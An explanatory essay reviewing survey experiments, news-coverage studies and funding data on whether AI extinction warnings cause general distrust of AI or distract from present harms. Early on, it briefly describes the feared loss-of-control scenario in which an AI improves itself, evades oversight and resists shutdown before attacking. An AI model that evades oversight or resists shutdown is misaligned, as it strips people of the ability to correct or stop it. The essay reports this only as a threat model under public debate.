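# Do warnings about AI extinction make people distrust AI in general? The survey evidence

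## What would count as general distrust, and how could a survey detect it?

An extinction warning is a claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Such warnings mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it. The AI that people encounter today includes chatbots, translation apps and programs that help radiologists read scans. Some executives and officials argue that talk of extinction turns the public against these tools as well. Surveys can test whether it does if the people writing the questions have defined what they want to measure.

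*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two ways people fear AI could cause a catastrophe. People might use very capable AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or they might lose control of the AI itself. In the usual story about loss of control, an AI helps build better versions of itself faster than its makers can follow, its goals turn out to differ from theirs, and it evades oversight and resists shutdown until it can attack. Insiders call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe p(doom). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 25%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is guessing. The estimates may not be comparable, because "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization, or a loss of control over society, to others. Scribner notes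 that experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Taken literally, then, the warning gives people little reason to avoid using them.

Three public appeals stand out. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and the heads of two leading AI labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On 22 October 2025 a group that included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed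 safely and controllably and until there is "strong public buy-in", in the Future of Life Institute's wording. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

### Who blames the warnings, and who does not

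Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has repeatedly complained about such talk. He worries about spillover, which is a warning's effect on attitudes to AI the warning was not about. TechSpot quotes him as saying that well-respected people with an "end of the world narrative" have done "a lot of damage", although he granted that it would be too simple to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if people scare the country into seeing AI as a sort of nuclear bomb, "everybody hates AI". They were arguing about chip exports to China, and the bomb was an analogy, not a forecast of extinction. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that by July he was calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and saying that the greater danger lay in scaring workers and companies away from using AI.

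*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a bolder claim by David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it has manufactured public distrust. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who traced the money to a small circle of donors. But her total includes money for studying or reducing the risk, not just for publicity, and the largest donor on her list rejected the description.

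OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in April 2026 that some of the talk about AI was not responsible and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). He was speaking after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home and investigators found a manifesto about human extinction. This case is evidence that a warning can feed an extreme reaction in one person, but it is not evidence about the public.

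Huang sells more chips the more AI grows, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out, but that doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that these critics use "doom" to mean much more than extinction. When Sacks complained in March 2026 that AI chiefs were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", the remarks that Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) listed were mainly about lost white-collar jobs and social upheaval. Huang treats fears of extinction and job losses as one. Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026) describes an interview in which he dismissed as "ridiculous" both the existential threat and the loss of half of all entry-level jobs, and gave a shortage of software engineers as his example of the harm from such warnings. Predictions of unemployment may put people off AI, but that wouldn't show that warnings about extinction do.

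Others think the public has its own reasons for distrusting AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the philanthropic movement to which Sacks traces the money), told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the things billionaires talk about. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, lists five causes: AI companies' own predictions of mass unemployment, AI that employers and search engines impose on people, data centers, a loss of trust in technology firms that began before chatbots, and the public's association of AI with a few very rich men. Krugman in effect agrees with Huang that frightening talk can frighten people, but he means talk about jobs, which he thinks the companies adopted to impress investors.

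In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he was surprised that people who build AI are "so filled with doom" when they discuss it. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, replied that executives mistake real grievances for a messaging problem. Amodei largely agrees. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the causes "go back decades" and that curing cancer would win back trust, but a cheerful marketing campaign would not. Amodei is one of the best-known people to issue warnings, so he has an interest in blaming something other than the warnings. Nobody in these exchanges cites a test of how warnings affect the people who hear them.

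### Four predictions

If reading a warning makes somebody think worse of superintelligence, what happens to their other opinions about AI?

The spillover hypothesis is that fear of extinction spreads to AI in general, because most people don't think about each kind of AI separately. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to extinction reduces concern about present harms, meaning damage that AI does or could do now, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" of not addressing known harms. That is partly a charge about executives' motives, and a survey can test only the part about the public's attention. The addition hypothesis, by contrast, is that the new fear joins the old ones, which stay as strong or grow stronger.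 The containment hypothesis is that only views of superintelligence change. Campaigners who want a taboo on superintelligence, a shared norm that makes building it unthinkable and not merely disadvantageous, need something like containment if they also want people to keep the useful kinds of AI.

A pollster could test these predictions by asking people how concerned they are about job loss or misinformation, and whether they would want their hospital to use AI to help read their scans. The predictions imply the following changes in the answers after an extinction warning.

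| Prediction | Concern about present harms | Willingness to have AI help read one's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | No firm forecast; a rise would fit | Falls |
| Distraction | Falls | No forecast |
| Addition | Holds or rises | No forecast |
| Containment | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Because of the blanks, the four are not strict alternatives. Distraction and addition contradict each other about present harms, as spillover and containment do about useful AI. But a warning could easily produce both addition and spillover, and addition and containment can both be true if concern about present harms holds steady. The questionnaire also needs an item on superintelligence itself. If answers to that item don't change, the warning failed to shift views even on its own subject, so unchanged answers to the other items are not evidence for containment.

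### Five attitudes that polls merge

General distrust means a negative view of AI as a whole, including uses that the warning does not concern. Pollsters often try to detect it with one broad question, such as whether AI will do more harm than good. But a negative answer can express at least five attitudes: belief that a risk is real, worry about that risk, distrust of AI companies, support for rules, and rejection of useful products.

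We can score an invented respondent, Ruth, from 0 to 10 on each, where 10 is the most wary answer. She thinks superintelligence is quite likely to end badly for everyone, so belief gets an 8. She rarely thinks about it because she has a sick mother and a mortgage, so worry gets a 2. She would not trust an AI company with her home address (9), and she wants the government to license the most powerful systems (9). But she drafts her letters with a chatbot every morning and was glad when her clinic ran an AI check on her mammogram, so rejecting useful products gets a 1. These scores average 5.8, which doesn't reflect any of her opinions.

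Now Ruth reads an extinction warning. Her belief rises to 10, her worry to 4 and her support for rules to 10, while the other two scores don't change. Her average rises to 6.8. A pollster who published only the average would report that the warning had made Ruth distrust AI, even though she would still use the chatbot the next morning.

Of the five, rejection of useful products is the clearest evidence of general distrust, especially when the pollster names a use that the warning did not cover. The pollster should ask what people would choose as well as what they do, because, as Krugman observes, a good deal of AI use is not voluntary. An office worker, for example, may use AI all day and detest it. Belief in the extinction risk and worry about it do not reveal general distrust, since those are what the warning is meant to change. Support for rules is also a poor sign, because people want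 safety inspectors at airlines and still fly. Trust in companies is harder to interpret. The firms that sell the chatbots are also the ones trying to build superintelligence, and a person can consistently find a firm's chatbot reliable while thinking the firm unfit to handle anything stronger.

A respondent who has just read about extinction may take "AI" in the next question to mean superintelligence, when an hour earlier she would have thought of a homework helper. Her rating of "AI" then falls even though her opinion of homework helpers has not changed. Asking about specific uses of AI avoids this problem but makes the survey longer.

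### What each kind of survey can show about cause

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their later answers. In an invented example, 1,000 people read an extinction warning and another 1,000, the control group, read nothing. Afterwards, 46% of the readers and 40% of the control group say they would refuse AI help with a scan. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should otherwise be alike, so the gap of 6 percentage points is an estimate of the warning's effect. The 95% margin of error on that gap is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/1000 + 0.40 × 0.60/1000), or about 4.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 10.3 points.

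This arithmetic makes containment hard to establish. A survey of this size would usually miss a real spillover of 3 points, so a finding of "no significant effect" may only mean that the sample was too small. Surveys can also show effects that aren't real. A researcher who asks 20 questions and applies the usual 5% threshold to each should expect about one "significant" difference by chance, even if the message had no effect. Careful researchers therefore preregister their studies, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. They also report P values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested at once. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect.

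What the comparison group reads also matters. If it reads nothing, the experiment can't separate the effect of the extinction content from the effect of reading any bleak paragraph about AI. Because Huang and Sacks mix extinction with unemployment so freely, a third group that reads only about lost jobs would be worth paying for. Even a well-designed experiment typically measures how one message, read once, affects answers given a few minutes later. Months of headlines may have a larger effect, or the effect of a single message may fade within days. By late 2026 many people in any control group had already seen the warnings in the news, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than the effect on someone who had never heard of the idea.

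A repeated poll puts the same question to a fresh sample every few months or years, so it can register the effects of events outside the survey. It is most useful for ruling out causes that came too late. Krugman uses it this way. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans over the years whether technology companies have a good or bad effect on the country, and he argues that the goodwill of 2015 was gone by 2022, before the 2023 statement could have affected it. Timing is much weaker evidence that a warning did cause a change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI labs were already worried about public dislike and anger at data centers before the researchers spoke out in September 2026, and that an election was coming. A change in opinion between August and October could come from any of these. Pollsters can do somewhat better by interviewing the same people twice and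 comparing those who heard the warnings with those who didn't, but people choose their own news, so the two groups will have differed from the start.

A single poll shows how many people hold an opinion and which opinions go together, but it shows very little about cause. If people who have heard extinction warnings like AI less than people who haven't, the warnings may have put them off, they may have disliked AI already and gone looking for warnings, or an old suspicion of technology firms may explain both. Asking respondents for their reasons helps a bit, though people are not very reliable at identifying what changed their minds. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Sacks supported his theory of manufactured distrust with polling in which Chinese respondents were far more likely than Americans to say that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. People in China have no doubt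 heard less from American donors, but they also have a different press, government and recent experience of economic growth, and such a poll can't show which of these accounts for the gap.

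## Do extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms?

The best-known form of the distraction hypothesis appeared in a *Nature* editorial in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The headline was "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks is.

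Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse corporate labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urge the public and regulators not to be misled. Bender made the argument again in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

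Critics of the warnings disagree about whether they help AI companies. Huang thinks they scare customers away. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a *Nature* editorial as arguing that talk of doom helps AI companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. Both could be right if investors and customers react differently. But the distraction argument has also appealed to people inside the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative.

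Most people who claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms do not explain how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is true, but it doesn't show what people would otherwise have paid attention to. A woman who spends ten minutes reading about superintelligence might otherwise have read about biased hiring software, or about football. She might also never have thought about AI before, and go on to read about the hiring software next. We therefore need data to tell whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

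### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim as it applies to individuals. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered survey experiments. They ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

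Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or slant.

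Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways. They rated how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the problem was to happen within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). Hoes and Gilardi used only the capability question in Study 1, then realized that people might be answering it with both likelihood and impact in mind. They asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3.

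The extinction headlines changed readers' opinions about existential harm, so the studies could test whether they also drew concern away from present harms. Compared with the control group, people who read these headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3, with adjusted P values of 0.01 or less. But on a ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, with an adjusted P value of 0.25. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

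| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study | Change against control group | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
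| Impact | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The distraction hypothesis predicts decreases, but only one of the changes is a decrease. The only change that remains significant at the 5% level after adjustment is the increase of 0.18 in Study 1. This gives some support to the addition hypothesis, but the increase was smaller in Study 3, at 0.12, and was not significant after adjustment. The capability question is also a doubtful measure of concern. Someone who has just read that AI could end civilization may conclude that it is powerful enough to spread misinformation, yet be no more upset about misinformation than before.

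The 0.42 fall in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in the data, and an adjusted P value of 0.051 is no reason to ignore it. Perhaps losing a job seems less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the same headlines raised the perceived likelihood of present harms by 0.36 in the same study. If the headlines moved a hypothetical participant by the average amounts, ratings of 7 out of 10 for both likelihood and impact would become 7.36 and 6.58. Multiplying the two ratings, as a crude measure of expected harm, gives 48.4 with the headlines and 49 without them, so she would have about as much reason to care about present harms as before.

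### How large a fall could Study 3 have missed?

Study 3's ten-point ratings of present harms showed no significant change, but 95% intervals are needed to show how large a fall the data rule out. Hoes and Gilardi give no standard errors in the main text, but they can be calculated from the P values. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. In a large sample, the P value depends only on z, the coefficient divided by its standard error. A P value of 0.27 corresponds to a z of 1.10. The standard error for the 0.14 rise in capability is therefore 0.14/1.10, or about 0.13, and the 95% interval is 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about −0.11 to +0.39. The same calculation gives intervals for the other two ten-point ratings.

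| Rating of present harms in Study 3 | Change | P | z | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.14 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.13 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
| Impact | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.15 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

None of the three intervals extends below −0.2 points, the average change if one reader in five lowered her rating by one step and nobody else changed theirs. Correcting for multiple comparisons would move that limit to about −0.25. Study 3 is therefore evidence against a large fall in concern.

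The results for impact are less consistent when Study 2 is included. Study 2's estimate of the effect was −0.42, with a P value below 0.005, so its z was at least 2.8 in size and its standard error at most 0.15. The other estimate was +0.11. The two are 0.53 apart, and the standard error of that gap is about √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap this wide would occur about once in a hundred comparisons.

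A gap like this is more likely to appear when you pick the two most different results after seeing them all, but differences between the studies could also matter. In Study 2, half the participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas in Study 3 everyone rated all the statements. The average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.05. A small effect on perceived impact, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, is therefore still possible.

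### What five headlines cannot test

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. About three would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone, so the adjusted P values deserve the most weight. The adjustment weakens the evidence for the rises in capability and likelihood as well as for the fall in impact. Many of the other hypotheses concerned different outcomes, including feelings toward AI, which are relevant to general distrust rather than distraction.

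The participants were paid volunteers from one website, balanced for ideology and gender but not necessarily typical in age, education or interest in technology. They read the headlines once and answered immediately. A rewritten headline may also affect people less than a resignation letter from somebody who built the systems. The data come from the first half of 2024, when fewer people had heard an insider give such warnings.

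A more basic difficulty is that the control group read nothing. In ordinary life, a story about extinction may replace one about job loss on the front page, so readers learn less about job loss. The experiments did not reproduce this displacement. The closest test would compare people who read about extinction with those who read about present harms, and other researchers could run it because Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code online. Separate ratings have a similar weakness, because a participant can give everything a 9, while a voter who writes to her senator about one subject has to choose. The researchers asked participants to rank outcomes in some of the studies, but the coefficients in the main text concern only the separate ratings.

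In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants did rate present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, which is sensible given that some are already happening. They rated the impact of the two about equally. A high level of concern about present harms doesn't rule out distraction, since it might have been higher still without the warnings. The evidence against distraction is the comparison with the control group.

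Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, called the article a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the efforts of the coalitions that influence policy, and said he no longer saw distraction in either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), however, treat the question as contested in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They read the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling whether it happens in agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

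### Has extinction crowded other harms out of the news?

News articles about AI's harms mention existential risks much less often than societal or legal ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came up in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job loss and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasions of privacy in 32.9%. These shares are approximate because the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort the harms, and they judged about 15% of its choices plainly wrong when they checked a sample by hand. Paywalls also kept them from most of the articles they had located.

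*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, sorted overlapping data from six countries under a different scheme. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of the American articles, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 20.0%. The second category includes ordinary malfunctions, so the 20.0% is not a measure of extinction coverage alone. Within that category, right-leaning outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails.

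The Spanish press looks quite different. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined six newspapers in the year after ChatGPT's release and classified 547 statements according to who or what was at risk. Civilization and humanity came first with 27.7%, followed by individuals with 26.5%, while the economy had 17.9%. The researchers suspect that some technology executives promote distant risks to divert attention from immediate ones, but they did not test this. Part of the contrast with the 7.2% probably comes from their method. They searched for the word "risk", which people who talk about extinction use often, but a report on a wrongful arrest would count only if the journalist used that word. The year they studied also included the May 2023 statement and the burst of publicity around it.

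None of these percentages shows whether one subject displaced another. If a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year, 40 of them about bias, and 200 the next year, 60 of them about bias, the share about bias falls from 40% to 30% even though the number rises by half. AI coverage did grow in Spain, where the six newspapers ran 98 articles on AI in December 2022 and 411 in November 2023. Extinction stories could easily have taken their space from subjects that had nothing to do with AI.

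Talk of danger in general grew too. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, counted the types of situation that sentences about AI describe, and found that the share involving danger rose from 1.76% before ChatGPT to 2.19% after it. Journalists also more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were, which gives the critics some support, because vague warnings are little help to people fighting a biased algorithm. But North American coverage still dealt with present harms. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of thousands of news stories published up to September 2024, and found that "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were among the words that set North American coverage apart from that of China, India and the Middle East. Much of the difference reflects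 the generally gloomier tone of North American news, but it would be unlikely if editors there had lost interest in present harms.

### Money and legislation

The claim that extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms is more plausible where resources are fixed, as in a grant budget or a legislature's calendar. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other, but they think this breaks down when funders rank causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, then by this measure even a 1% chance of averting it outweighs any harm to people alive today, such as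 a wrongful arrest. They point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship program placed someone with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who later led the Senate's work on AI policy.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million and that the British government convened an international summit on AI risks in 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also note that the Center helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, and cite critics who say that such bills steer debate away from tangible problems.

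This evidence shows that people worried about extinction have gained money and access, but not that they took either from people working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues went through the argument premise by premise and found this gap repeatedly. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction warnings. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, even though they played down the dangers of their products. One coauthor works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the paper's examples.

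California is the most telling example. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on extinction risk, partly because he thought its focus on the largest models overlooked risks from smaller, specialized ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. The British summit a few days later better supports the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with catastrophic ones. Its organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

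Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an analysis of public attention after the spring of 2023, when extinction first became a major news story. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring than in the months before it. A statistical model of the search data found that interest in extinction had mostly negligible effects on interest in present harms, except that more interest in extinction went with somewhat less interest in copyright. The model assumed that no outside event affected both kinds of search except through interest in AI generally, and its author conceded that this was not accurate. Grants are more concrete evidence than searches, and the Ford Foundation's grants for work on present harms grew. It gave $1.1 million over two years to Hanna's institute in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave $1.33 million over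 three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than all its earlier grants to that group combined. These sums are tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's, but they grew when the distraction hypothesis predicts they would shrink. However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a slower effect would not have shown up yet.

Extinction warnings and present harms surely compete for some resources. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent extinction, so a lab with limited staff has to choose between the two goals. The institutional evidence has no control group, because nobody can observe the legislation of 2023 and 2024 in a world without extinction warnings. Policymakers' shift away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit may offer a substitute comparison. Brookings' *Are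 AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes that shift because resources are limited. If extinction had been crowding out present harms, hearings, grants and rules on bias or job loss should have increased afterwards, unless something else, such as enthusiasm for investment, drew the attention instead.

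## Do the warnings make people think worse of AI as a whole?

An extinction warning can lower someone's opinion of AI without changing how much they worry about job loss. Very few experiments test for this directly. The closest one found a drop too small to distinguish from chance, and it dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested other kinds of bad news about AI and measured trust and use more carefully, but their results are only indirect evidence of what extinction warnings would do.

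### One sentence about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI as computers' ability to make decisions and think much as humans do. A randomly chosen 490 also read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Another 504 read that it can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, 473 read both statements, and the 469 in the control group read only the definition. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

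The control group averaged 2.50, the people who read the warning averaged 2.41, and those who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59. Neither of the last two averages differed significantly from the control group's, but they did differ significantly from each other. We would expect this if each sentence shifted opinion slightly and the survey was large enough to detect only the two shifts combined.

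Most participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly household robots, or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences (P = 0.01). Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning beside the film villains and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence beside the virtual assistants. That gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. Still, a warning may damage AI's reputation more when it appears beside pictures of film villains.

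The warning was only part of a sentence, and it mentioned both extinction and disruption to people's lives. The questions were also broad, so some readers may have been thinking of superintelligence when they answered and may have had no objection to a program that reads scans.

### What an equivalence test adds

In an ordinary significance test, the starting assumption is that the message had no effect, and a small survey often provides too little evidence to reject that assumption even when it is false.

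An equivalence test starts by assuming that an effect is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule that out. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest change they would care about, called the margin. They then test separately for a fall at least as large as the margin and a rise at least as large. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. They can check this by seeing whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

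Bingaman and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their published figures are enough for a rough one. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.93 in both the warned and control groups. The standard error of the gap between their means is therefore 0.93 × √(1/469 + 1/490), or about 0.060 points, and the 90% interval for the gap is −0.09 ± 1.645 × 0.060, or −0.19 to +0.01.

A margin of 0.2 points is the fall we'd see if one reader in five answered one step lower on all three questions. The interval fits inside that margin, so the data rule out a fall that large. With a margin of 0.1, the test fails because the interval includes falls of up to 0.19.

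The data pass only narrowly at a margin of 0.2, and nobody chose that margin in advance. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the data pass. The survey company also had to weight its sample to match the population, which usually widens such intervals, and a slightly wider one would fail. Even if the warning had no effect, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.1 points. So the 2020 data are decent evidence that one frightening sentence doesn't cause a collapse in support for AI, but they are no evidence against a small fall, which is their best single estimate.

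### Benefits and feelings in the Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could answer this question better. Participants in all three of their studies rated AI's benefits as well as its risks, and those in Study 2 also reported their feelings toward AI. The main text gives no coefficients for how the extinction headlines affected benefit ratings or feelings, because the paper is about distraction.

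Feelings toward AI are much closer to general distrust than ratings of its benefits are. A reader who learns that AI might be powerful enough to end civilization could rate its benefits higher without liking it any better. Study 2 had about 750 people in each group, if the groups were equal. That is about 50% more than in the groups Bingaman and colleagues compared, and the headlines were longer than a single sentence. Because the data are public, anyone could run an equivalence test on the feelings question without a new survey.

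### Bad news about electricity

A complaint about one aspect of AI can lower people's opinion of other aspects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a paragraph about AI's energy use, including a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. Others read a paragraph about AI's potential to save energy in buildings, and a control group read neither. The table shows how the negative paragraph changed people's answers, on scales from −100 to +100.

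| Outcome | Change against control group | P |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on the environment | −29.4 | below 0.0001 (one-sided) |
| Expected effect of AI on humanity | −10.5 | 0.001 |
| Expected effect of AI on one's own life | −5.7 | 0.032 |
| Expected effect of AI on one's own work | −5.7 | 0.047 |
| Planned use of chatbots over the next six months | −9.3 | below 0.0001 (one-sided) |
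| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −4.1 | 0.230 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | 0.027 (one-sided) |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3 | 0.017 (one-sided) |

A one-sided P value counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, so it is half the size of an ordinary two-sided one when the result goes in that direction. On a two-sided test, the increase in support for rules has a P value of about 0.054, just above the 0.05 threshold. The changes for subsidies, one's own life and one's own work are no longer statistically significant when the researchers leave out controls for factors such as age and previous AI use.

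Beyond the environment itself, the most reliable changes were that people rated AI's expected effect on humanity lower and planned to use chatbots less. It isn't clear that either is spillover. Climate change affects humanity, so anyone who believes AI makes it worse has a reason to lower that rating. The paragraph also named ChatGPT, and people who want to save electricity can use it less. The subsidy question is a better test, since the paragraph had nothing to do with heating systems, but its result is fragile. The bad news also had no significant effect when the researchers asked people to choose between AI-enabled and traditional versions of a thermostat, a fridge, a security camera and a washing machine.

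The good news about AI gives a clearer hint that people lump different kinds of AI together. Participants who read that AI could save energy in buildings said they were more likely to buy a chatbot subscription, by 8.0 points (P = 0.021), although the paragraph wasn't about chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers may put very different technologies into a single category called "AI". But these participants did not plan to use chatbots more than the control group did, which is odd if their opinion of chatbots had improved.

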